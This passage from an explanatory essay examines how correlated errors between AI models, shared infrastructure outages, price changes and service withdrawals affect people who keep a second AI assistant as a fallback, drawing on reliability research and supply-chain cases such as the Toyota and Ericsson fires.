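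Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of that 387 average, and a majority vote is very effective against one bad program. It was much less effective against mistakes that several programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed in 419 cases.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages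 or prompts.

The same pattern appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

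Random picking is a lenient standard, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But when two models give the same wrong answer, a person who uses one to check the other is equally badly off whatever the reason. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture.

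They then simulated how this could affect job applicants, for whom each employer is a separate route to an interview. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its candidates. If 20 firms ranked candidates at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible method would reject, so shared error does not explain the whole difference.

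Later studies mostly agree that a different company's name is a poor guarantee of different mistakes:

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | 568 forecasting questions for GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model | Errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | Judging which of two answers is better | Errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as among Gemini models (0.40) |
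| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Rough numerical estimates by 15 small models | Errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values, with no clear difference between related and unrelated models |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also compared leading models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On the same test set, the two groups' errors correlated at only 0.07. The leading models were more accurate, so the pairs with the least correlated errors each included a weaker model. The experiment does not identify the cause, but the result fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that accurate models tend to make the same errors. Someone who wants a second opinion on a leading assistant's work may therefore learn more from a weaker model of a different kind than from the assistant's closest competitor.

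### Why checking pairs is not enough

All these figures compare models two at a time, which isn't enough to determine how often every channel fails at once. Suppose three tools are each down half the time, and knowing the state of any one doesn't help predict the state of any other. If all three are fully independent, they are all down one-eighth of the time. But if the number of tools down is always odd, with each possible combination equally likely, all three are down a quarter of the time, even though each pair is still independent. If the number is always even, they are never all down together.

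Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and measured its importance with 67 models from 21 providers. A common way to describe shared errors, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses to choose groups of models, is to give model *j* a hidden score on each question,

*Z*ⱼ = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) *ξ*ⱼ.

Here *U* is a component common to all the models, *ξ*ⱼ is specific to model *j*, and ρ is the strength of the common component. A model errs if its score falls below a threshold. Chen fitted this kind of description to the pairwise results on a set of competition mathematics problems. It predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems, but they failed together on 5.2%.

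That 5.2% is only 17 of 330 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Chen attributes the gap to a group of problems that every model gets wrong, which resembles the shared cause in the beta-factor model more than a general tendency to err together. No method that selects one of the 67 answers can be right on more than 94.8% of these problems, just as extra tools could not bring joint downtime below 8.8 hours.

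### Errors and outages

The risk that two assistants make the same mistakes is separate from the risk that they stop working at the same time. The same open-weight model will make much the same mistakes on a laptop as in a data centre, but a network failure cuts off only the copy in the data centre. Two very different models hosted in one cloud region may make different mistakes, but both stop working if the region fails. Ron and colleagues note that their experiment did not test protection against network outages, and the other studies of model errors do not measure it either.

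When A and B tend to make the same errors, B is a worse check on A's work but no worse as a replacement. If B made exactly A's mistakes and no others, a person could switch to it during an outage of A with no loss of quality. When A and B tend to have outages at the same time, B can still check A's answers while both are running, but it is a poor fallback because it is likely to be down when A is. A person may therefore need one tool as a fallback and another to check A's work.

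Redundancy also works better against outages than against wrong answers because people can see which tool is working. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Someone who could always tell which model was right would score 98.4%. People facing an outage are nearly in that position, because one working tool among 15 is enough and is easy to find.

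### When a backup makes things worse

In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government against reformers who regarded overlapping agencies as waste. He essentially applied the parallel formula to organisations. An administration that needs every office to work is a series system, so the failure of any one office can bring it down. Overlapping offices can make the administration more reliable than any one of them. Landau did not defend all duplication, because it helps only if the overlapping parts can fail separately.

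In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have so many interacting parts, and problems spread through them so quickly, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. A safety device adds another part that can fail and interact with the rest. The political scientist Scott Sagan drew on this theory in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) to warn that the guards American officials were adding at nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could reduce security. A new guard might be a disloyal insider who can defeat the others' work. Guards may also be less watchful because they count on their colleagues, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

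Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system to examine these mechanisms. Common-cause failures could make additional guards harmful, and guards' reliance on colleagues made that effect worse. Extra risk-taking did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows which mechanisms can make added guards harmful under its assumptions, but it doesn't show how often this happens at real facilities.

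Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's argument proves only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, which Sagan acknowledged, and not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start by assessing the risks.

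The objection about complexity can be quantified for A and B. Suppose a company installs a program that sends every request to A, or to B when A is down. Both channels then depend on the program. With independent failures, A and B together are available 99.95% of the time, so if the program is down more than about 0.95% of the time, A alone would be more reliable. A person who switches to B by hand when A stops avoids this risk. Knight and Leveson mention the same danger in hardware, where the extra components of a redundant system can make it less reliable overall.

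People may rely on a model that checks another model's work, just as they rely on colleagues. If model B has approved model A's work, a person may read it less carefully. But Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. If the person relies on B's approval instead of reading the work, more mistakes may get through than without B.

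Only severe extra risk-taking would cancel B's protection against having no channel at all. If the person responded to having B by switching to a cheaper and less reliable A, A's availability could fall to 80% before both channels were down as often as the original A was down on its own, since 0.20 × 0.05 is 1%. But the person would be worse off in average value once A's availability fell below about 97.7%. The shared cause in the beta-factor example also takes both channels down for 8.8 hours a year, however reliable A is.

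## What supply-chain research shows about second suppliers

Manufacturers have chosen between one channel and two for decades, and researchers can see the effects of their mistakes in sales figures. Single sourcing means buying a part from only one supplier, and dual sourcing means buying it regularly from two. A firm can also keep an inventory of parts to use during a stoppage, or it can use contingent sourcing, which means buying from another supplier only after the first has stopped. The person in the running example treats B as a contingent source.

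### Short stoppages and long ones

Tomlin (2006), in *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies*, modelled a firm with two possible suppliers, one unreliable and the other reliable but more expensive. The reliable supplier may or may not be able to raise its output when the unreliable one stops. Tomlin proved that if it cannot, and if the unreliable supplier has unlimited capacity, a firm that cares only about average results will choose a single strategy instead of mixing several.

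A hypothetical factory illustrates what the choice depends on. It needs one part a day and loses $200 for each day without one. Storing a part costs 10 cents a day, and the reliable supplier charges $1 more per part than the usual one. The usual supplier works 99% of the time in both of two cases, stopping for either one day in every 100 or 30 days in every 3,000, which is about once in eight years. In an emergency, the reliable supplier needs five days to start and charges $20 extra per part.

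| Strategy | Average daily cost, one-day stoppages | Average daily cost, 30-day stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the losses | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Store enough parts for a whole stoppage | $0.10 | $3.00 |
| Always buy from the reliable supplier | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Call the reliable supplier in an emergency | $2.00 | $0.50 |

If a supplier stops for one day every 100 days, a stored part saves $200 and costs $10 to store over that time. If it stops for 30 days in a row every 3,000 days, the part still saves $200 but costs $300 to store. Storage is therefore worth its cost against short, frequent stoppages but not against long, rare ones, even though the supplier's availability is 99% in both cases. An emergency supplier is more useful in long stoppages, because a one-day stoppage ends before it can start supplying parts. A National Academies review also reports that the best strategy changes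 as disruptions become longer or more frequent.

The backup's capacity matters too. If the reliable supplier could meet only half of the factory's needs in an emergency, the $0.50 in the table would rise to $1.25, and the factory would do better to buy from that supplier all the time. If the supplier could meet all of the factory's needs and start after one day instead of five, the figure would fall to $0.26.

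Unlike Tomlin's reliable supplier, B is both worse and less reliable than A, so it makes sense only as an emergency source. Its usefulness depends on how soon it can take over and how much of the work it can do. The person cannot store hours of an assistant's help as a factory stores parts, but finishing work early has much the same effect. For example, a lecturer who prepares on Monday for a Thursday class has a three-day buffer.

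### Ranking suppliers by the damage of losing them

To use a table like this one, a firm has to know how often its supplier will stop for a month. Firms rarely know how often fires or floods will cause such a stoppage. In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) describe a method they developed with Ford. It first estimates how much damage the loss of each supplier site would do, whatever the cause, and leaves for later how likely that loss is.

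The method uses two measures. Time to recover is how long a site needs to return to full operation after a disruption. Time to survive is how long the firm can carry on without any loss of performance while that site is down. For a single part, let *d* be the number the firm needs each day, *c* the number it can get elsewhere each day, and *s* the number in stock. If *c* is less than *d*, then

time to survive = *s*/(*d* − *c*).

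If the site takes *t* days to recover, and *t* is longer than the time to survive, the firm will be short of (*d* − *c*)*t* − *s* parts. A firm that needs 20 parts a day (*d*), can get five a day elsewhere (*c*) and has 60 in stock (*s*) can survive for four days. If recovery takes ten days, it will be 90 parts short.

Ford's system does a larger version of this calculation. It removes each site in turn for as long as that site would take to recover, and finds the best response, which may be to move stock, use other sources or idle some plants. The site's score is the loss that remains, in vehicles or profit. Suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they can recover, so Ford first looks for sites with a short time to survive and questions those suppliers more closely. An error in a supplier's estimate matters little if Ford can survive without the site for much longer than the supplier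 says it needs to recover.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues give reasons for leaving probabilities until later. Managers can seldom estimate the chance of a rare disaster, and they tend to distrust or ignore such estimates. The damage often depends on how long a stoppage lasts rather than its cause, and the practical remedies are often the same for a fire as for a flood.

One analysis estimated how much vehicle production Ford would lose if it lost any one of 4,534 supplier sites. It found no loss for 2,773 sites and a very high loss for 408. The size of the loss was unrelated to how much Ford spent at the site. A shortage of one low-cost sensor, which the purchasing staff had given little attention, could have stopped production of many vehicles. Ford had been monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would hardly have mattered.

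Such a ranking shows where to look but not how much to spend, because a billion-dollar disaster may be too unlikely to justify an expensive precaution. The scores also assume that the firm responds in the best possible way, which is optimistic in a crisis. Simchi-Levi and colleagues present the method as a supplement to ordinary risk analysis.

The method suits individuals because few can estimate the chance that a provider will close their account, but most can work out what they would lose in a month without it. As with Ford's sensor, the most damaging thing to lose may be cheap, such as a free e-mail address that receives the login codes for all their other accounts.

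Time to survive also measures B's value without using probabilities. Suppose the person has 40 working hours to finish a report that takes 24 hours with A. Without B, the person can lose A for 16 hours and still finish on time. If B works at 60% of A's speed, the person can lose A for all 40 hours, because B alone can finish the report in that time. This assumes that B keeps working and that the report is among the eight outcomes B can bring about.

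### What disasters at suppliers do to their customers

Large firms have purchasing departments and plenty of money, so they might be able to replace a stricken supplier before their sales suffer. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, tested this with 41 American natural disasters between 1980 and 2013 that each did more than $1 billion of damage. An accounting rule requires listed American companies to name any customer that provides more than 10% of their sales, and the researchers used these reports to link suppliers with customers. They compared the sales growth of firms that had a supplier in a disaster area with that of other firms. They left out customers within 300 miles of the supplier, to avoid counting a disaster's direct damage to the customer.

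When a disaster hit a supplier, the customer's sales growth fell by two to three percentage points on average, from a typical rate of about 10%, even though these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' production costs. Sales did not rebound above their normal level afterwards, so the customers seem to have lost those sales permanently. The customers' share prices also fell by about 1%. Across the sample, customers lost $2.40 in sales for each dollar of sales their suppliers lost.

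Barrot and Sauvagnat found no effect on a firm when a disaster hit a supplier it had used only in the past or would use only in the future. This makes it unlikely that the disasters hurt customers in other ways, such as by reducing demand in a region where supplier and customer both sold their products.

Most of the damage came from suppliers that were hard to replace. The researchers identified these suppliers in three ways and found a similar pattern each time. The ranges in the table cover estimates made with and without adjusting for the customer's size, age and profitability.

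| Sign that a supplier is hard to replace | Fall in customer's sales growth, hard-to-replace supplier | Fall in customer's sales growth, other supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Its industry makes specialised goods that buyers do not trade on exchanges | 4.3 to 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| It spends heavily on research | 3.2 to 3.9 points | 1.1 to 1.8 points |
| It has many recent patents | 3.4 to 3.9 points | 1.6 to 2.0 points |

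Most of the figures in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. The disasters did not hit the hard-to-replace suppliers any harder than the others, so the difference seems to come from the customers' trouble finding a substitute.

Sales growth at the firm's other suppliers also fell, by 3.8 points, presumably because a manufacturer that lacks one part has less use for the rest. The same can happen with a person's tools when one prepares material for another. If an assistant normally turns recordings into text, its failure also leaves the program that searches the text with nothing new to search.

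In a summary for VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest that strikes and changes of management at a supplier would have similar effects. Their percentages describe large companies over several months and don't measure how much an individual would lose. The finding about substitutes is easier to apply to individuals. An assistant that answers everyday questions resembles the suppliers in the last column, because many other tools can answer the same questions. An assistant that holds two years of a lecturer's drafts and course plans is much harder to replace, even if the subscription costs the same.

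### Two fires

On 1 February 1997, a fire destroyed almost all of the production lines at a plant of Aisin Seiki, which made a small brake valve for nearly all Toyota vehicles. Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997), in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, reconstructed the events from interviews at six of the companies involved. The plant had made 32,500 valves a day, each costing no more than 1,400 yen, and Toyota had two or three days' stock of them. Some of the special machines lost in the fire could take months to replace.

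By Tuesday, nearly all of Toyota's plants had stopped. Aisin had set up an emergency unit while the lines were still burning, and it was soon faxing drawings to any company that might help. Sixty-two firms agreed to make valves, most of them for the first time. One of them, the sewing-machine maker Brother, had never produced a car part. The firms used slower, general-purpose machines and often had to find or make their own drills. A small supplier of Aisin's finished the first prototype within three days. Toyota's plants began to reopen on Thursday, and by the following Monday all of them were running again, at slightly below the planned volume. Aisin itself was then making less than a tenth of the valves.

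The rescue was quick but expensive. Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles, though it said it later made up most of them through overtime. Nishiguchi and Beaudet expected final losses of 20 to 30 billion yen. Two other carmakers that used Aisin's valves, Isuzu and Suzuki, avoided the shutdown. Isuzu had five days' worth of stock and Suzuki had 34 days' worth, and both could switch production to models that used a different valve.

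Three years later, on 17 March 2000, lightning struck a power line in New Mexico, and a fire started in a Philips chip plant (Mukherjee, 2008, *The Spider's Strategy*). *The problem with mobile phones*, part of Ericsson's company history, describes a blaze so small that staff put it out before the fire brigade arrived. But smoke and soot stopped production for months. Nokia and Ericsson were the plant's largest customers and, according to a business-school case study by Walker and Wilson, together took 40% of its chips.

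Philips promised both companies that the plant would be back at full speed within days. Without waiting to see whether it would be, Nokia began redesigning its circuit board and sent managers to the Philips head office to demand extra supplies. *Ericsson versus Nokia* (2008) adds that Nokia tied up spare capacity at other Philips plants and at every other supplier it could find. At Ericsson, Walker and Wilson report, the technician who received the news did not tell his supervisors until early April. Ericsson had chosen a single source a few years earlier to simplify its supply chain, and by the time it looked for another, Nokia had taken the available capacity.

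Ericsson estimates that it fell about seven million phones short, and *Ericsson versus Nokia* puts the lost sales at $400 million. The fire probably wasn't the only reason Ericsson left the phone business, although the same article blames it. Ericsson's phone division lost 24 billion Swedish kronor in 2000, but the company attributed half of that to restructuring, and in October its board was also asking for better battery life and faster design work.

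Toyota and Ericsson had both relied on a single source, so the number of suppliers does not explain why Toyota recovered in days and Ericsson did not. Aisin and Toyota reacted within hours, whereas Ericsson took weeks. Toyota's part was also easier to replace, because any good machine shop could make a brake valve, though slowly, while an advanced chip needs a specialised factory. And Toyota's suppliers worked together to fill the gap, while Nokia and Ericsson competed for the same spare capacity.

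Contingent sourcing in general is vulnerable when many customers turn to the same backup at once, as B is if all of A's users switch to it. A firm that has reserved capacity is therefore safer than one that only knows whom to call. Similarly, a person who already has an account with B is better off than one who plans to open an account during an outage, when B's provider may be turning new customers away.

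### What a second supplier costs

After the fire, Nishiguchi and Beaudet heard that Toyota would probably go on buying almost all of these valves from Aisin. In CommerceNet's *Toyota Manages Quick Recovery from Fire*, a Toyota manager calls the arrangement a calculated risk. Aisin could make the valves cheaply because it made so many, and it passed on the savings. Nishiguchi and Beaudet add that using a single supplier simplifies purchasing and quality control and makes it easier to build trust. That trust helped during the crisis, since companies began making valves before anyone had agreed on payment.

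Dividing a small order between two suppliers can leave the buyer with little influence over either. Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe this problem for cheap but vital parts at Ford. The company spends too little on them to make a supplier open a second site, and a good alternative supplier may not exist because a few manufacturers often dominate the market. One remedy they suggest is to use the same standard part in more vehicles, which makes the orders large enough for Ford to demand two sites. Ford would then depend more heavily on one supplier in order to have redundancy between that supplier's sites.

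Many Japanese carmakers use a compromise that Nishiguchi and Beaudet call parallel sourcing. One supplier makes a part for one model, and a competitor makes a slightly different version for another model. Each supplier gets the full volume for its model, and the carmaker always has two firms that know how to do similar work. A person could likewise give B one regular task. If the task takes an hour a month and B produces $40 less in that hour than A would, this costs $480 a year, a large share of the $1,140 that B is worth to someone who works 2,000 hours. The cost is much lower if B does the task nearly as well as A.

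The second supplier doesn't need a large share of the work. *How Much Flexibility Does It Take to Mitigate Supply Chain Risks?*, a chapter based on research by Tang and Tomlin, concludes from simple models that a small amount of flexibility is enough. Norrman and Jansson (2004), in *Ericsson's proactive supply chain risk management approach after a serious sub‐supplier accident*, argue that firms should seek an efficient level of risk and prevention rather than minimize risk.

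Ericsson chose to pay for redundancy. Norrman and Wieland (2020) report in *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time* that it runs three manufacturing sites and divides final assembly between two contractors, though one of each would be enough. But between 2002 and 2007, when few incidents affected the company, the attention to risk that had followed the Philips fire slowly faded, partly because key people had retired.

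### Suppliers behind the suppliers

A firm can pay all these costs and still get little protection if both of its suppliers buy from the same third company. This is the common-cause failure described in the previous section, except that the firm may not know its suppliers share a source. Ford has up to ten tiers of suppliers between itself and its raw materials, and car-part makers have been reluctant to say who supplies them. During the 2011 floods in Thailand, a disruption at one second-tier supplier led Ford to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines.

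Competitors can share most of their suppliers. Barrot and Sauvagnat quote Ford's chief executive, who told the US Senate in 2008 that the collapse of a domestic rival would threaten Ford because their supplier networks overlapped by 80%. Each carmaker's orders helped keep the others' suppliers in business. Two AI assistants from rival companies could similarly depend on each other if both ran in a computing centre that needed both companies' business to stay open.

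Ericsson deals with hidden dependence by mapping its supply chain. Its staff enter the location of an incident, and within minutes a program lists every plant and office nearby, including those of suppliers' suppliers. Norrman and Wieland happened to see the results when they arrived for interviews in Stockholm on 18 June 2018. An earthquake had struck Osaka that morning, and Ericsson had already identified the suppliers in the area, contacted them and concluded that it didn't need to do anything more.

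An ordinary subscriber cannot make an AI company reveal which cloud regions or chips it uses. But the subscriber has perhaps a dozen important channels, not thousands, and can identify many of the parts they share from home, including the bank card used to pay for both assistants.

### Why a seller may create its own competitor

Sometimes someone other than the buyer wants a second source. Suppose a company can use B for free, but A would make each hour of its work worth $40 more than B would. The company expects to use A for 1,000 hours, but must first spend $10,000 on adapting its software and training its staff. A's provider offers it at $20 an hour. At that price, the company would gain $20,000 from using A, or $10,000 after the cost of adapting.

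But once the company has spent the $10,000, the provider can raise the price to nearly $40, and the company will still be better off staying than returning to B. It would then gain almost nothing from using A and be about $10,000 worse off overall. A company that foresees this will refuse the offer, and the provider will earn nothing.

The provider can solve the problem by licensing another firm to sell the same product. If competition between the two sellers keeps the price at $20, the company can safely adapt. Even if the provider gets only half of the sales, it earns $10,000 instead of nothing. A contract could also fix the price, but a contract that guarantees quality, prompt repairs or continued development is harder to write. A rival seller gives the provider a reason to provide those too.

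A licensed copy is an unusually good fallback in one respect, since the buyer can switch without learning anything new or accepting a weaker product. It protects against a price rise or a fire at one seller's plant, but not against a fault in the shared design or the original provider cancelling the licence. An open-weight model removes most of the risk of cancellation for people who have already downloaded it, because they can run it themselves or pay any willing host to do so.

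This reasoning applies only while the provider still needs to win customers. Once its customers have adapted, a provider has less to gain from a competitor, so the best time to ask for a second source is before moving everything onto the first. A large company can make a second source a condition of its order, but a single subscriber has no such influence and can't count on the help that Aisin received. The 62 firms that helped Aisin had strong reasons to cooperate, because many were losing money every day Toyota's plants stood still and wanted its future orders. Few companies would lose anything if one person's assistant stopped working, so that person has to arrange a fallback in advance.

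## Outages, price changes and withdrawal of AI services

A person can lose an AI assistant in three main ways. The service can break down for a while (an outage). The provider can raise the price or allow less use for the same money. Or the provider can end or restrict access, by choice or under legal orders (a withdrawal). Someone who relies on an assistant needs different precautions for a one-day stoppage than for a month-long one, just as a factory does.

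| | Outage | Price change | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually minutes or hours | Until the provider changes its terms again | Often permanent |
| Warning | Usually none | From none to several weeks | From none to several months |
| Who loses access | Many users of a service at once | Everyone on a plan, or only its heaviest users | One account, one company, one country or everyone |
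| Whether someone chose it | No | Yes, the provider | Yes, the provider or a government |

An availability percentage describes outages well because they are frequent, short and affect many customers in much the same way. A few months of records are enough to estimate how often a service fails, and one quarter's figure is a reasonable guide to the next.

Withdrawals are so rare that someone who has kept an account for three years without trouble has learned very little about the risk of losing it. Even if accounts like theirs closed at random at an average rate of one a year, the chance of three years without a closure would be e^(−3), or 5%. A provider's availability percentage doesn't capture this risk either, because it measures whether the service is running. It stays the same if the provider closes one person's account or triples the price.

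Including the risk of withdrawal in A's average availability doesn't solve the problem. Suppose A's provider has a 2% chance of withdrawing it each year, and the person needs three months to find an equally good replacement and adapt to it. The average loss is 0.02 × 2,190 hours, or about 44 hours a year, which lowers A's availability from 99% to 98.5%. Slightly more frequent outages would produce the same figure, but the risk of withdrawal means losing nothing extra in 49 years out of 50 and losing A for three months in the other.

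For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, B would be worth 500 hours × $57, or $28,500, during those three months. Multiplying that by 2% gives $570 a year, on top of the $1,140 that B is worth because of outages. The 2% is invented, however, and a user has no good way to estimate the real figure.

### How often AI services fail

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the outages and incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published up to the end of August 2024.

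| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from the start of one incident to the next | 4.0 days | 4.8 days |
| Median time to resolve an incident | 79 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Average time to resolve an incident | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Average availability | 99.66% | 99.84% |

The average repair takes much longer than the median one because a few incidents last a very long time. More than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours at all three companies, but 6% to 8% lasted over a day, and a fallback matters most in those.

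The availability figures look too good for services with an incident every four or five days. Many incidents are too minor to count as outages, and providers such as OpenAI count a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 of a minute. If a day has *M* minutes of major outage and *P* minutes of partial outage, its availability is

1 − (*M* + 0.3*P*)/1,440.

The formula counts an hour of partial outage as 18 minutes, even for someone who is shut out completely. This weighting reduced ChatGPT's total outage from 5,185 minutes to 2,744. OpenAI warns on its status page that its figures are aggregates and that a customer's availability may depend on their subscription and the model they use.

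Incidents were also more common on weekdays at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific Time. The running example assumes that A's downtime is spread evenly over day and night, so someone who works 2,000 hours a year loses A for 20 of them. If downtime were twice as likely in a working hour as in any other hour, that person would lose A for about 33 working hours, and B would be worth about $1,860 a year instead of $1,140.

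Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a larger registry that covers 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. It lists 303 disruptions to Anthropic's developer products that lasted between an hour and a day, totaling 838 hours, and 175 such disruptions at OpenAI, totaling 887 hours. The average disruption therefore lasted 2.8 hours at Anthropic and 5.1 hours at OpenAI. Chu and colleagues had also found that ChatGPT took longer than Claude to recover.

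Providers' own uptime figures for 2026 are close to the 99% in the running example, or 21.6 hours of downtime in 90 days. The table converts the published percentages into hours. The April figure comes from the Uptime Institute (2026), which called it substandard for businesses. Anthropic published the figures for June (Anthropic, 2026) and August, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected those for September.

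| 90 days up to | Claude website and apps | Claude API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | – | 20.5 hours | – |
| 10 June 2026 | 25.5 hours | 17.9 hours | – |
| 26 August 2026 | 13.8 hours | 11.7 hours | – |
| 4 September 2026 | 13.0 hours | 10.8 hours | 7.8 hours |

Claude's availability improved over these months after a bad start to the year. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises an analysis of problems that American users reported to the website Downdetector. The analysis counted the days on which reports about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days in total in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, of which Claude had 39. Some of the increase is probably due to Claude's growth, since the same fault produces more complaints when more people use the service.

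These averages also don't show how incidents cluster. In Anthropic's log for the first half of November 2026, most days have no incident. But on 13 November, users had trouble logging in for about two hours, and a wider disturbance began 71 minutes after Anthropic declared the login problem resolved. Someone who had just moved their work back from a fallback would have had to switch again.

### What people lose in an outage

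Wu also measured how outages affect people who write programs that trade automatically on the Ethereum blockchain. The blockchain publicly records both new programs and trades, so Wu could tell whether an outage slowed programming, trading or both.

On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day and 66% the day after, then rose to 123% on the fourth day, so some of the missing releases seem to have been only delayed. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, with a margin of error from almost no loss to a loss of 31%.

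Programs that were already running traded as usual. This suggests that other users could also protect themselves easily by having an assistant write a spreadsheet formula or script, which still works when the assistant is down, so they don't have to wait for it to redo the calculation each time. The blockchain doesn't record which programmers use AI, so the figures describe the whole group and probably understate the effect on those who rely on AI most.

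### When several services fail together

Chu and colleagues reported no correlation between outages at different companies and concluded that users could keep one company's service as a backup for another's. But their counts don't show that Claude and ChatGPT fail independently. ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with 11% of days over ChatGPT's whole record. Seven days are too few to establish a link, though, and two outages on the same day may not overlap.

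Two failures in late 2025 showed how a shared cause of failure could arise. In one, on the night of 19 October, programs could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three independent copies of a program keep the database's internet addresses up to date, so that losing one copy does no harm. One copy, running unusually late, overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list while it was in use. The fault arose from the interaction of copies that were each doing their ordinary job, which is the kind of danger Perrow saw in added safety devices.

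AWS restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half. The backlog overwhelmed the system that starts new servers, which depended on the database. Automatic health checks then took working equipment out of service. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025), users lost access to ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, among many other services. Chu and colleagues had described OpenAI as relying on Microsoft's cloud, so a customer who had checked where ChatGPT ran would have had little reason to worry about an AWS outage.

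Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, failed on 18 November 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), written by the company's chief executive, traces the failure to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated visitors. The file then exceeded a fixed size limit in the software that reads it, and the software crashed. Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes, and at first only some versions were too large, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Most traffic was flowing after about three hours, and everything worked again after nearly six.

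SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT among the services that went down and cites reports of problems with Claude. Anyone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both, even though rival companies run them and neither company had made a mistake.

Outsiders can rarely tell how common such shared causes are. Wu found that 95% of providers' incident reports give no cause. Among the longer disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud provider, 20% from changes to software or settings, and 19% from too much demand. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined Microsoft's services, also found that infrastructure was the main cause.

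The simultaneous failures of 3 September 2026 remain unexplained. Many press reports blamed a Microsoft data-centre region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history that day. Sources also disagree about which services failed. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) includes Gemini, but Notebookcheck found no official notice of a Gemini outage and reports that the service stayed up.

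Failures close together in time need not have a common cause. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had technical failures within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication of a link between the outages or of an attack. Microsoft attributed its outage partly to a failure during a server upgrade. AI may still contribute indirectly, because organisations are rushing to fix security flaws that AI tools have found, and rushed fixes can cause new faults.

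The Microsoft failure did spread to another company's assistant. For more than 24 hours on 12 and 13 November, Claude users who had connected it to Microsoft 365 got errors when they asked it to search their mail or calendar, even while Claude itself was working. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, would have been a poor fallback because that month's Microsoft outage interrupted it too.

### Price changes and usage limits

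In June 2025, the company behind Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, changed its $20 monthly plan. The old plan included 500 fast requests. The new one included $20 worth of model use at the prices that model makers charge developers. Some customers used this up quickly and were charged more than they expected. In July, the company apologised and offered refunds. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it would add weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions from 28 August. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

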